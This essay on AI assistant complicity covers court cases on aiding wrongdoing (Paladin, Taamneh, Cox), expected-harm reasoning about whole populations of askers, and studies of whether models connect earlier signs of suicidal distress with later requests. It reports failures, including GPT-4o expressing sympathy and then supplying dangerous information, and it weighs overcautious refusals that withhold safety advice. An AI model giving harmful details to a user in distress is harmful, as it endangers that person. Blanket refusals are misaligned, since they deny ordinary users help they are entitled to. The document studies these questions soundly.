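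Paladin tried to soften its concession by explaining that it had "intended" criminals to use the book only in the sense that it knew they would be among its readers. This would have turned an admission of purpose into one of general knowledge. The Fourth Circuit held Paladin to its original concession and added that a jury could find a criminal purpose even without it. The book described itself as an instruction book on murder and urged hesitant readers on. In its catalogue, Paladin promised to teach readers how to avoid being caught and ended with "For academic study only!", which a jury could take as sarcasm. The court also thought a jury could reject the lawful uses that Paladin suggested, such as informing the police about killers' techniques.

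Because Paladin had conceded so much, the case did not decide whether general knowledge would have been enough. The court did say that the First Amendment might sometimes rule out liability based on "mere foreseeability or knowledge" that someone could misuse information. Otherwise, people who publish to "large, undifferentiated audiences" might face more lawsuits than they could tolerate. But a large audience does not protect a publisher that intends to help criminals. The court cited an earlier case about a man who mailed instructions for making illegal drugs to countless customers he had never met.

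The court also suggested how general knowledge can come close to specific knowledge. Buyers of *Hit Man* usually had to send for a catalogue, choose the book from its description and post a second form. A jury could conclude that the few people who did this were already contemplating murder or highly susceptible to it, and that selling them the book was no different from handing it to somebody known to be interested in killing. A general assistant's audience is about as varied as any product's could be, but a product advertised as a way to secretly read a partner's messages attracts people interested in doing that, even if it has a million customers.

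### Terrorists on a platform and pirates on a network

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court considered companies that did not want wrongdoers among their users. A gunman acting for the Islamic State killed 39 people at a nightclub in Istanbul on 1 January 2017. The family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Facebook, Google and Twitter under a law that allows claims against anyone who aids and abets international terrorism by knowingly providing substantial assistance. The family alleged that the companies had known for years that the group used their services to recruit and raise money, and had done too little to remove it.

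At the hearing, Justice Clarence Thomas asked about someone who lends a gun to a friend, knowing that the friend is a mugger, a murderer and a burglar but not what he will do with the gun. The platforms, by contrast, knew roughly what crimes to expect but not which accounts would contribute to them. The lender's ignorance seems a much weaker excuse, because he knows who is dangerous and can refuse to lend that person the gun. An assistant is in the lender's position when a user says that he wants to punish his former wife for leaving him and then asks how to find out where she lives. The user may only mean to shout at her, but the assistant knows enough to decline.

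Thomas then wrote the unanimous opinion in the companies' favour. The companies had dealt with the Islamic State at arm's length, as they did with everyone else, and their recommendation systems matched its videos to interested viewers as they would any other videos. The family had not shown a close enough connection between that general service and the nightclub attack. Thomas compared the platforms to telephones and email, which criminals also use. He accepted that a supplier could still be liable in other cases, such as if it provided an ordinary service in an unusual way, or sold goods so dangerous that supplying them to terrorists would itself be aiding an attack. A court needs more evidence that the helper meant to take part when the help is remote from the wrong, and less when it is direct and substantial.

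*Cox v. Sony*, which the Court decided on 25 March 2026, went further because Cox, a broadband provider with millions of subscribers, had been told which accounts were involved. A firm working for the music industry notified Cox of more than 160,000 instances of alleged piracy linked to its subscribers' internet addresses. Cox sent warnings and suspended some accounts. According to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), the music companies argued that this was inadequate and sued Cox for continuing to serve the infringers. They won a billion-dollar verdict at trial.

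Thomas again wrote for the Court, which held that a provider is liable for its customers' infringement only if it intended them to use the service to infringe. AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026) identifies two ways to prove that intent. One is to show that the provider actively induced the infringement, for example by advertising the service as a way to get free music. The other is to show that it sold a service tailored to infringement, which in the Court's earlier cases meant one with no substantial lawful use. Cox had done neither. According to the law firm Sterne Kessler, a provider is not liable merely because it continues to serve known infringers.

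The notices gave Cox imperfect knowledge, because an internet address identifies a connection and not the person using it. A notice might concern a teenager, a lodger or a neighbour who had guessed the password. Cox still knew more than Twitter had, but it escaped liability even though its knowledge concerned particular customers. So did Lauria, whose answering service took messages for customers he knew to be prostitutes.

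All nine justices agreed on the result, but Schmitz (2026) notes in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment, et al* that Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, concurred only in the judgment. Sotomayor objected to limiting liability to those two routes. AIPLA, an association of intellectual property lawyers that had made a similar argument to the Court, reports that she would have kept the older "material contribution" test, which asks whether someone who knows about an infringement contributed materially to it. She also thought a company could be liable for aiding and abetting, but that Cox was not, because nobody had shown that it meant to help particular infringers succeed. Her approach seems to leave more room than the majority's for examining a single act of help, since the majority's two routes concentrate on how a company designs and promotes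 its service.

### Why a tailored answer differs from a broadband line

The law firm Knobbe Martens suggests that *Cox* may have implications for generative AI services. The comparison is useful because a developer, like Cox, can say that it offers millions of people a general service that most of them use lawfully. But *Cox* is a copyright ruling and does not decide when an assistant is complicit in stalking or a death.

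This defence is strongest when the assistant tells everyone the same thing, like Fletcher's supplier who follows a regular practice of selling, and much weaker when it adapts an answer to one person's circumstances. Unlike Cox, which carried data without composing any of it, an assistant reads the request and writes something that would not otherwise exist, and its answer may solve the exact problem holding the user back.

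Refusing a request also does much less harm than cutting off an internet connection. If Cox disconnected a household, everyone in it would lose the connection they use to work, study and call for help, including people who had never copied a song. An assistant can decline one request and help with the next. The best excuse for serving users despite knowing that some will do harm is that the only way to stop those few is to cut off everyone. An assistant that can recognise a harmful request has less of an excuse than a broadband company.

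In *Rice*, the Fourth Circuit discusses a tax case in which the conduct of one man, Freeman, fell on both sides of this line. He held seminars protesting against American tax law, and prosecutors charged him with helping people to evade tax. The jury needed to consider his right to free speech where the evidence was that he had attacked the law's unfairness in general terms, but not where he had helped to prepare and review particular false returns. He held the same views in both settings and probably knew that some of his listeners would cheat, but he worked on a particular person's offence only when he helped with the returns.

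The majority's phrase "tailored to infringement" describes a whole service, so it does not capture this difference. A general assistant has many lawful uses and is not tailored to harm in that sense, so its developer might escape liability under *Cox* even for an answer carefully fitted to a crime. That may be a sensible limit on billion-dollar damages for copyright infringement, but it is a poor guide to whether the assistant should have given the answer.

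### Choosing for a thousand people at once

An assistant will treat users the same way if it cannot tell them apart, so it makes sense to decide how to treat them as a group. Askell and Carlsmith recommend this in the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026. The assistant should imagine everyone who might plausibly send it a message, say 1,000 people, and ask which response would be the best policy for the whole group. Some tasks are so dangerous that it should decline them even if only one sender in a thousand, or in a million, could use its help to harm others. Other tasks are fine to help with even if most senders have bad intentions, because the possible harm is small or the benefit to the rest is large.

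One can write the comparison as a sum:

Net benefit = (harmless askers × gain to each) − (misusers × uplift × harm)

Uplift is how much the answer raises the chance or severity of harm above what would happen without it. In an invented example, 1,000 people ask how to get into an email account without the password. Of these, 999 are locked out of their own accounts, and a full answer is worth 1 unit to each of them. The other wants to read somebody else's mail and will do 10,000 units of harm if he succeeds.

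If the assistant explains in general terms how account recovery works, the intruder learns little that he couldn't read on a help page. If this raises his chance of success by 5 percentage points, the expected harm is 500, which is less than the gain of 999, so answering is right. Explaining how to defeat the provider's identity checks might raise his chance by 50 points. The expected harm would then be 5,000, and answering would be wrong. The expected harm equals the gain when the answer raises his chance by just under 10 points.

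The size of the group makes no difference to the verdict. If a million people ask the question and the proportions stay the same, 1,000 of them are intruders, and the general explanation lets about 50 succeed who would otherwise have failed. The developer can be practically certain that people will suffer because of its answer, yet the gains still outweigh the harm by the same ratio. This fits Simons's view that scale does not turn a justified risk into a knowing wrong. "Somebody will misuse this" is also an unhelpful objection to an answer, because it is true of nearly everything and leaves out the share of users who will misuse the answer, the harm they will do and how much the answer helps them.

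Nobody knows these numbers for a real question, and small mistakes can reverse the result. With two intruders in the thousand instead of one, the general explanation does 998 units of good and 1,000 of harm. The calculation is therefore most useful when the benefit and harm are far apart. If a million curious people would each gain 1 unit from details of how to make a pathogen more infectious, and one sender could use them to do a billion units of harm, even a 1 per cent uplift would add ten times as much expected harm as everyone else gained. But suppose 900 out of 1,000 people who ask about common shoplifting methods are thieves who will each do 1 unit of harm, and the other 100 are shopkeepers who will each gain 1 unit. With a 5 per cent uplift, the expected harm is 45 units and the gain is 100, so the assistant should answer even though most of the people asking mean to steal.

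### What the sum leaves out

The sum adds up gains and losses regardless of who receives them. In the email example, 999 people each save a little trouble, and one woman may have her private emails read by a man she left. The moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagined a technician trapped under equipment at a television station during a World Cup match, getting painful electric shocks. Rescuing him at once would mean interrupting the broadcast. Most people think the station should rescue him immediately, however many viewers there are, because no viewer has a complaint nearly as serious as his.

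Scanlon's technician is certain to suffer, though, and people do accept small risks of serious harm for modest benefits to many others, as with roads. But most people who die on a road chose to travel on it and had benefited from roads all their lives, whereas the woman whose mail the intruder reads may never have used the assistant. Comparing a developer to a road builder therefore makes the developer look better than it should when the harm falls on outsiders. Fairness to the woman doesn't require the assistant to refuse everyone who has forgotten a password, since her own risk from any one answer is tiny. It does give the developer a reason to accept some inconvenience to its users to protect her, even where simply adding up the benefits and harms would not justify it.

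The sum also covers only answering and refusing, but an assistant could instead direct everyone to the provider's own recovery process. Suppose each honest user then gets 0.9 units instead of 1, because they have to do a little more themselves, and the intruder's chances rise by only 1 point.

| Reply | Gain to honest users | Uplift | Expected harm | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains recovery in general terms | 999 | 5% | 500 | 499 |
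| Explains how to defeat the identity checks | 999 | 50% | 5,000 | −4,001 |
| Directs everyone to the provider's recovery process | 899 | 1% | 100 | 799 |
| Refuses | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The general explanation passed the first test, but the third reply is better, so a positive total shows only that answering is better than refusing. A developer that defends a reply by pointing out that most users were honest must still explain why it didn't choose a safer one. The score of zero for a refusal is also too high if an honest user who gets no help turns to a fraudulent recovery service.

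Finally, the assistant need not give all 1,000 people the same reply. Suppose 100 of them mention that a former partner has changed the password, and the intruder is one of these. If the assistant gives the general explanation to the other 900 but not to the 100, the gain is 900 and the expected harm is zero. That is better than any single reply in the table, although 99 people go without the explanation because they resemble someone dangerous. Some of them may have shared an account with the former partner and have every right to use it. The assistant could reduce this unfairness by sending the 100 to the provider's recovery process.

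Askell and Carlsmith allow for such differences. They would have the assistant explain how to reset the password of an online bank account, but not help someone who asks how to reset his grandmother's password so that he can steal her money. His stated purpose distinguishes him from the many people who have forgotten a password and places him among the very few who intend to steal.

### When the user lies

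The man could also leave out the theft and say that his grandmother had asked him to help. Under the constitution's principle about false context, part of the responsibility would then shift to him, and an assistant behaves reasonably if it does its best on a sensible reading of the information it has. People judge one another similarly. A locksmith who opens a door for a convincing impostor has made a mistake, but the impostor deliberately hid the one fact that would have made the locksmith refuse.

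This shift in blame doesn't reduce the grandmother's loss, so an assistant choosing a policy has to count the full harm done by liars. It also has to expect some users to lie. If a developer knows that people often pretend to be locksmiths, it also knows in general that some users who say "I'm a locksmith" are impostors. Because anyone can type that claim, requiring it excludes only people who are unwilling to lie or haven't thought of it.

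So a believable lie may excuse the assistant's reply without excusing a policy of accepting every believable lie. The difference is small when the stakes are low and grows as they rise. Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgement to fixed rules, but think rules make the most sense where mistakes would be very costly or where flexibility would reward manipulation. They entirely rule out serious help with a biological weapons attack, so a user who wants such help gains nothing by pretending to be an expert, because the assistant would refuse a real expert too.

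A person can also be partly responsible for a harm that is fully someone else's fault. If the impostor is fully to blame for a burglary, the locksmith who let him in may still be somewhat to blame for not asking for proof of address. An assistant has fewer ways to check, which makes its mistakes more forgivable. But a developer that decided to offer a risky kind of help to people it cannot check knew it was taking that risk.

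### Stated intent in OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI reaches many of the same conclusions by sorting requests into categories. In an example from the first public draft of its Model Spec, released in May 2024, a user asks for tips on getting away with shoplifting and the assistant declines. The user then claims to run a small shop and asks which methods to look out for, and the assistant answers. OpenAI recognised that this might give a thief some ideas, but thought it impractical to withhold such information and held the human responsible for obeying the law.

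The example is odd because the user had already asked how to steal. The assistant therefore had evidence about this particular person, but the draft treated him as though he were any shopkeeper. The 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* keeps the shopkeeper but drops the earlier question about stealing. The assistant lists common methods but gives no detailed instructions. If a thief uses the list, OpenAI regards this as "human misuse rather than AI misbehavior" and may act against the user's account. OpenAI revised the document again on 18 August 2026. Its *Model Release Notes* describe changes on matters such as relationships with teenagers, false premises and the assistant's own limits, but none about users' intentions.

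Under the 2025 version, the assistant assumes good intentions when a request is ambiguous, but refuses once the user indicates an illicit purpose, even if it would have given anyone else the same information. For example, it will calculate the volume of a spherical bomb of a given size, but if the user wants the volume in order to buy enough explosives, it declines and doesn't offer the formula for the volume of a sphere either.

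The expected-harm sum cannot easily explain that refusal, because the formula is in school geometry books and the uplift is close to zero. OpenAI's stated reason is instead that helping would implicitly endorse the illicit behaviour, which is closer to Kutz's account of complicity as joining in. This suggests that specific knowledge does more than raise the probability of harm. Once the user has announced the plan, the calculation becomes part of it, and declining is reasonable even if it prevents no harm.

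OpenAI also says that the assistant should never ask about a user's intentions in order to decide whether to refuse. This rule has some merit, although it may look like wilful blindness, which means suspecting a fact and deliberately avoiding confirmation. Asking about intentions insults honest users, and dishonest ones will give whatever answer gets them help. But applying the rule too widely could do harm. Asking someone who seems distressed whether they are safe is a way of looking after them, and is worth doing whatever the assistant decides about the original request.

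### The objection that a policy dilutes the duty to this person

Thinking in policies can seem a cold way to treat someone who has come for help. A doctor who saw a frightened patient only as one of a thousand similar cases, most of them harmless, would be missing something. If the patient then died of a condition the doctor could have caught, the family would take little comfort in hearing that the approach worked well on average. A policy also lets a developer describe any particular death as an expected result of a good rule, and so never admit that the assistant failed the person who died.

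Part of the reply is that an assistant can treat someone as an individual only by responding to what it knows about them. If two conversations are identical, it cannot give one user special care without giving the same care to the other. Good doctors rely on averages too, since they know which symptoms are usually harmless from having seen, or read about, many other patients. But a doctor would be wrong to rely only on the average for everyone with a headache when the patient has also mentioned a stiff neck.

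The thousand imagined people should therefore be those who would send this message after this conversation, not everyone who might type the same final sentence. A policy for that group already reflects whatever the user has revealed. How much a particular remark changes the probabilities is a separate question, but an assistant that leaves the remark out has defined the group badly.

The objection is still right that users are owed more than a policy on whether to release information, because most people who confide in somebody want a response to what they said. It is also right that a developer could hide behind a policy's average results. When someone dies after an exchange that followed a generally sound policy, the developer should examine that conversation for anything that set the user apart, because average results don't show whether the assistant missed something. If the user had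 said they saw no reason to go on, the developer should compare them with other people who say that and later ask about a medicine, not with all the carers and nurses who ask the same question.

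## What earlier signs of distress prove about a later request

People who have said they see no reason to go on, and who later ask about a medicine, are more often in danger than other people who ask the same question. How much more often depends on how many people in danger say such things and how many safe people do. A distress signal is anything a user says or does in a conversation that raises the probability that they are in danger. "In danger" here means at serious risk of harming themselves now, as distinct from their risk of dying by suicide over the next ten years.

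### Updating by odds

The calculation is easiest with odds. If 1 person in 1,000 is in danger, the odds of danger are 1 to 999. A signal's likelihood ratio is how many times more often it appears among people in danger than among people who are not. By Bayes' rule:

Odds after the signal = odds before it × likelihood ratio

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 in 1,000 of the people who ask the assistant for a medicine's safe limit is in danger. Suppose also that 40 per cent of the people in danger have said earlier that they see no reason to go on, and that 1 per cent of the others have, which gives the remark a likelihood ratio of 40. Of 100,000 people who ask, 100 are in danger, and 40 of them have made the remark. Another 999 people have made it but are safe. The probability that someone who made the remark is in danger is therefore 40 out of 1,039, or about 3.8 per cent.

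Suppose the user has also mentioned giving away things they love, and that 40 per cent of people in danger do this compared with 2 per cent of others, a ratio of 20. Of the 1,039 people, 16 in danger and about 20 others show both signals, so the probability of danger rises to about 44 per cent.

The assistant still doesn't know that this user is in danger. The probability is slightly under one half, far from practical certainty and also below the "high probability" that the Model Penal Code accepts as knowledge of existing facts. But the risk is more than 400 times higher than for an unknown person asking the same question. An assistant that notices both signals and gives only the figure is therefore reckless unless something justifies the risk. One that never connects the signals with the question may be negligent, but neither assistant would be complicit under a standard that requires knowledge.

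The case is harder to judge from the first remark alone. It still seems reasonable to call a one in 26 chance a substantial risk when the worst outcome is a death and a more careful reply has very little downside. The same chance would hardly matter if the worst outcome were a wasted afternoon.

Silence is much weaker evidence than the remark. Sixty of the 100 people in danger never made such a remark, so a user who hasn't made one has about a 0.06 per cent chance of being in danger, compared with 0.1 per cent for everyone who asks.

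The jump from 3.9 to 44 per cent assumes that the two signals are independent within each group, so that people who show one are no more likely than others in their group to show the other. Real signals often have a common cause. Someone whose husband has just died may say they see no reason to go on and also give away his things, without being in danger. Suppose 10 per cent of the safe people who made the remark are giving things away, not 2 per cent. The second signal's ratio then falls from 20 to 4, and the probability after both signals is about 14 per cent, so an assistant that multiplied the original ratios would overstate the danger about threefold.

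The starting figure matters just as much:

| In danger among those who ask | After the remark | After a second, independent signal | After a second, correlated signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.4% | 7% | 1.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.9% | 44% | 14% |
| 1 in 100 | 29% | 89% | 62% |

No one knows the true starting figure for a question about a medicine. Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, cite an OpenAI estimate that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That estimate measures signs among all users, not danger among people who ask about medicines, so it shows only that 1 in 1,000 isn't an absurd starting figure.

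### What strengthens or weakens a signal

A remark's weight depends on its wording. "I see no reason to go on" could be about a job, a marriage or a life, while a statement that the user has decided how and when to die is hard to read any other way. Research on later deaths partly supports this. *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) found that the odds of dying by suicide were about 8.5 times higher among people who had reported plans or threats than among people who had not. For people who had reported a wish to die, the odds were about 3 times higher. Only four studies had recorded plans and only two a wish to die, so the difference is only suggestive. Assistants also handle explicit statements best. Peart and colleagues describe an earlier test in which the model DeepSeek-R1 responded appropriately to 96 per cent of explicit expressions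 of suicidal thoughts and 52 per cent of implicit ones.

The age of an earlier sign affects what it proves. *Passive Sensing in the Prediction of Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors* notes that first suicidal thoughts often come years before an attempt, but that people often move from thinking to acting within days or hours. A remark from last spring is therefore fair evidence that the user has had such thoughts, but both that remark and a cheerful conversation last week are weak evidence about the user's state tonight. An assistant that cannot see when each message was written may not be able to tell whether forty messages span twenty minutes or three weeks.

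If a user makes the same remark five times in one evening, the last four mostly restate the first and add little evidence. The same remark on five different days is stronger evidence, because a single bad evening is unlikely to explain it. When the danger comes from someone else, the pattern may be most of the evidence. Peart and colleagues describe a British government analysis of domestic homicides that identified six cases in which practitioners said they might have judged the risk differently if they had considered earlier assessments together. In some of these cases, the police had assessed each incident separately.

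A user may retract the remark by saying "I was joking" when the assistant asks about it. Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* relays, from a *New York Times* article, a literature review's finding that about half of those who died by suicide had denied any such intent in the week or month before their death. A denial is still some evidence of safety, because nearly everyone who is not in danger would also deny being in danger. If 50 per cent of people in danger and 95 per cent of others would deny it, a denial has a ratio of 0.53 and would lower the risk after the remark from 3.9 per cent to about 2 per cent, which is twenty times the starting figure. A retraction deserves even less weight if the user offers it only after the assistant has declined to answer, because someone who badly wants the answer has a reason to say "I was joking" whether or not it is true.

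A fictional or professional reason also lowers the probability of danger only to the extent that people in danger would give it less often than other people would. A user who has spent an hour on chapter three and then asks what a character might find in a bathroom cabinet has given a reason that few people would bother to fake. That reason is weaker evidence of safety if the character shares the user's age, town and recent divorce, or if the user wants precise details that no reader of the novel would notice were missing. Someone who says they are a nurse, and asks about doses by body weight the way a nurse would, has given some evidence about their job but much less about whether they are in danger.

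A sign of distress from a separate conversation has further weaknesses as evidence. Two people may share an account, so the person who was in despair on Tuesday may not be the one asking on Friday. The assistant may also have only a summary of what the user said, which could leave out context such as a joke just before it. Within a single conversation, the earlier remark and the later question almost certainly come from the same person, and the assistant can reread the exact words.

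### How poorly anyone predicts suicide

Clinical research gives good reason to distrust a likelihood ratio as high as 40. McHugh and colleagues pooled 71 studies of nearly 4.7 million people, of whom 5,811 later died by suicide. They estimated that 41 per cent of those who died had expressed suicidal thoughts at an earlier assessment, against 14 per cent of the rest. That ratio of about 3 would raise a risk of 1 in 1,000 to only about 3 in 1,000. Outside psychiatric care the figures were 22 and 4 per cent, a ratio of about 5.5. In the cohort studies, which followed people for nine years on average, 1.7 per cent of those who had expressed suicidal thoughts died by suicide, compared with 0.3 per cent in the non-psychiatric groups. Results varied enormously between studies, and the researchers could not explain most of the variation.

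Knowing more about a person's suicidal thoughts may not help much to predict suicide either. *Known unknowns and unknown unknowns in suicide risk assessment* describes a meta-analysis which found that, among patients with mood disorders, those with suicidal thoughts were not significantly more likely to die by suicide than those without. *Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (2017), by Franklin and colleagues, drew on 365 studies from fifty years of research and found that single risk factors predicted suicidal thoughts and behaviour only slightly better than chance. A later review, *Suicide risk assessment*, makes the fair objection that therapists form an overall impression rather than relying on one or two factors. Franklin's analysis did not test such impressions.

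Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, reviewed 53 studies of algorithms that combine many factors, based on 35 million records. The pooled likelihood ratios for a high-risk classification ranged from 6.5 to 9.9. The researchers then applied Bayes' rule with a ratio of 10 throughout, and the results varied with how common the outcome already was. In the general population, where about 1 person in 10,000 dies by suicide in a year, a high-risk classification would mean a 0.1 per cent chance of dying by suicide. Among people who had recently left hospital after harming themselves, 2 per cent of whom die by suicide within a year, it would mean 17 per cent. The same patients have a 16 per cent chance of harming themselves again, and for those classified as high-risk, it would be 66 per cent.

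Clinicians who meet their patients face the same problem. Peart and colleagues cite a British inquiry into 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. At the last contact, staff had judged 88 per cent of them to be at low or no immediate risk. Even accurate judgments could produce a high figure, because a very large low-risk group can have more deaths than a small high-risk group.

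These studies measure who later dies, often over years, whereas the invented ratio of 40 concerns who is in danger during a conversation, which is what the assistant needs to know. The studies count a person in acute danger who gets help and lives as a false alarm. The ratio for present danger could therefore be well above 3, though this research doesn't show that it is as high as 40.

Techdirt argues that if experts cannot predict suicide even in patients they treat, people should be very wary of blaming a chatbot for one. This is a good reason not to assume that the assistant should have foreseen every death that follows a sad remark, but it doesn't justify ignoring the remark. McHugh and colleagues show that suicidal thoughts predict suicide poorly, yet still say that every patient who expresses them needs a careful clinical assessment, because the thoughts are themselves a sign of serious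 distress. Spittal and colleagues similarly recommend a needs assessment and good aftercare for all hospital patients who have harmed themselves, rather than rationing care by predicted risk.

An assistant can likewise acknowledge what the user said, ask about it and take more care over the medicine without first estimating whether the user will be alive next year. A developer also cannot assume that users who say nothing are safe, since about 60 per cent of the people who died in McHugh's studies had expressed no suicidal thoughts when assessed. Routine answers about medicines should therefore include the usual safety advice, whoever is asking.

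### Whether assistants use what users have told them

In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health*, Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) tested how models respond to indirect requests. In one test, a user says they have just lost their job, then asks for public information that is harmless to most people but dangerous to someone who is suicidal. Either part is ordinary by itself. Models at the time responded appropriately to prompts suggesting suicidal thoughts in only about 80 per cent of cases, even with a system prompt based on clinical guidelines. Sixteen human therapists responded appropriately in 93 per cent of cases, but that figure covers all the symptoms in the experiment, including delusions and mania, so the two are not directly comparable.

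In one failure especially relevant to blame, GPT-4o said it was sorry about the job, suggested a mental health professional, and then supplied the information anyway. It had noticed the distress in the functional sense that the distress changed what it wrote. An assistant that does this is closer to recklessness than one that misses the bad news, even though its sympathy makes it look more careful.

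Much of the research from 2026 concerns distress that users reveal a little at a time. Peart and colleagues worked with three community mental health support workers in London to write nine scenarios about depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. Each had five cues, such as poor sleep or withdrawing from friends, inside an everyday conversation about things like cooking and replying to a friend. The researchers tested every model both ways. In some runs all five cues came in the user's twenty-first message, and in others the same cues arrived one at a time over the 21 messages. Two of the support workers had decided beforehand how strong a reply each scenario called for, and spreading out the cues almost never changed their minds. It changed the models' replies a great deal:

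| Model | Met the standard, cues together | Met the standard, cues spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

The very low figures partly reflect a demanding standard. With the cues spread out, GPT-5.5 still suggested some kind of support in 71 per cent of conversations, but the support workers usually wanted something firmer. The researchers scored only the reply to the last message, so a model got no credit for urging the user at message eleven to see a doctor if it didn't repeat the advice in that reply. They also tested the models without the system prompts, memory and safety classifiers that companies add to their products. None of this explains why Claude Opus 5 did so much better under the same conditions. Its result matters for negligence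 because it is hard to argue that no reasonable assistant could have connected the cues when one already on sale usually did.

In *Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the ordinary consumer versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese assistant Doubao. They wrote eight five-message stories in which a user's risk of suicide rises, and four about people in great distress who were not suicidal. The assistants gave appropriate help in time in 42 per cent of the risk cases when they saw each message in isolation, 50 per cent in a normal conversation, and 88 per cent when the researchers put everything the user had said into one prompt and told the assistant to consider all of it. ChatGPT, however, did about as well in a normal conversation as with the combined prompt.

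The gathered prompt also caused more false alarms. In the four control stories, about people who were not suicidal, the assistants wrongly identified a risk of suicide in 22 per cent of replies, up from 12 per cent with isolated messages. Correct recognition in the risk stories rose from 65 to 85 per cent. Alarms were therefore about 5.6 times as common in the risk stories as in the control stories with isolated messages, but only about 3.9 times as common with the gathered prompt. The assistants may have become more easily alarmed without becoming better at telling the two groups apart, though four control stories are too few to be sure.

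Length by itself may also weaken recognition. Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, inserted statements with and without suicidal thoughts at different depths in transcripts, most of them from real psychotherapy. They tested 49 models, and every model family got worse at telling the statements apart as the conversation grew, while eight clinicians stayed steady over 200 turns. At that depth, eight of the nine proprietary models still outperformed the clinicians. Among the best models, the content of the earlier conversation explained the decline better than its length did. Repeating the instructions reversed most of these models' decline on therapy transcripts, so a developer that knows about the problem can do something about it. *SuiChat-CN* (2026), which covers more than 258,000 messages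 from Chinese group chats, reports that models also assess risk less well without the surrounding dialogue.

Assistants do much better when distress is the subject of the conversation. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels et al., 2026) ran 125 configurations of models through 200 simulated mental health conversations of up to 20 turns. The configurations averaged 99.8 out of 100 for clinical judgement. They averaged 80 for exploring the risk, for example by asking about the user's circumstances and what keeps them safe, with scores ranging from 22 to 93. The contrast with Peart's results suggests that the main difficulty is noticing distress while doing something else. An assistant faces this difficulty when a user asks for help with a letter and a recipe before mentioning the medicine.

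A model can recognise a crisis without responding well to it. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) scored 25 models on 718 conversations written by clinicians and crisis counsellors. In 35 per cent of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it left out at least one step towards practical help that the clinicians wanted, such as naming a particular crisis service. This is less alarming given that only 5.5 per cent of those conversations offered no route to human help at any point. Models scored 68.5 per cent on conversations of several turns and 74.2 per cent on single exchanges, but the scenarios differed and most of the longer conversations had only three user messages, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of length.

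Experts disagree about how serious a risk is and when it becomes visible. In K-Bench, pairs of clinicians agreed on the severity of a suicide risk only 66 per cent of the time. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) reports that a layered safety system and human annotators almost always agreed on whether a conversation contained risk, but less often on the message at which it first appeared. This makes it harder to judge blame by what the assistant had reason to suspect when it answered. Reasonable people may agree that the assistant should have noticed the risk by the end of a conversation, but disagree about whether it should have noticed by message 20 or message 35.

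### OpenAI's tests of May 2026

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (14 May 2026) describes new training that helps ChatGPT connect an ambiguous request with earlier signs of distress or harmful intent. For risks that span several conversations, OpenAI had a separate model write safety summaries, which are short factual notes about earlier context. OpenAI keeps these summaries for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when they bear on a serious safety concern. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to create a summary and how long it should count.

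OpenAI built tests from difficult cases and measured how often the model gave the intended safe response:

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% improvement | 16% improvement |
| Several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% improvement | 52% improvement |

The percentages show that the changes helped in the cases OpenAI chose, but OpenAI published no starting rates, so we can't tell how often ChatGPT still gets such cases wrong. If the 50 per cent is a relative gain, safe responses might have risen from 20 to 30 per cent of cases, which would mean the model still fails most of the time, or from 60 to 90 per cent. If OpenAI meant percentage points, the rise could have been from 40 to 90 per cent. The 52 per cent gain for harm to others is no evidence that ChatGPT now handles those cases better than suicide and self-harm, since the starting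 rate for harm to others may have been much lower.

The summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factuality over more than 4,000 evaluations. Good averages can still hide a few serious mistakes, such as a note that attributes a friend's suicidal thoughts to the user. The lower factuality score is more worrying because a false note could affect the user's later, unrelated conversations. OpenAI also found that people had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without the summaries. That is reassuring about ordinary chats, but it doesn't measure how often false alarms occur. If a mistaken note made one conversation in a thousand go badly wrong, a comparison of overall preferences would probably miss it.

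Independent tests have produced mixed results. Peart and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 in June and July, after OpenAI's announcement, and found that it handled scattered cues badly. But they used the API, without the features OpenAI adds to ChatGPT, and most of their scenarios involved milder distress than the acute cases OpenAI had worked on. Liu and colleagues tested a newer model in ChatGPT itself in July and August and found no loss in normal conversations. Their result fits OpenAI's account, but it is based on eight stories, tested with the assistant's memory switched off.

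### The cost of seeing danger everywhere

With the invented numbers, about 25 people in no danger make the remark for every person in danger who makes it, so any response the assistant chooses will mostly affect people who are safe. If it asks how they are, 25 safe people have to answer a slightly awkward question. If it refuses to discuss the medicine, it withholds safety information from those 25, many of whom are going through a hard time, and from the person in danger.

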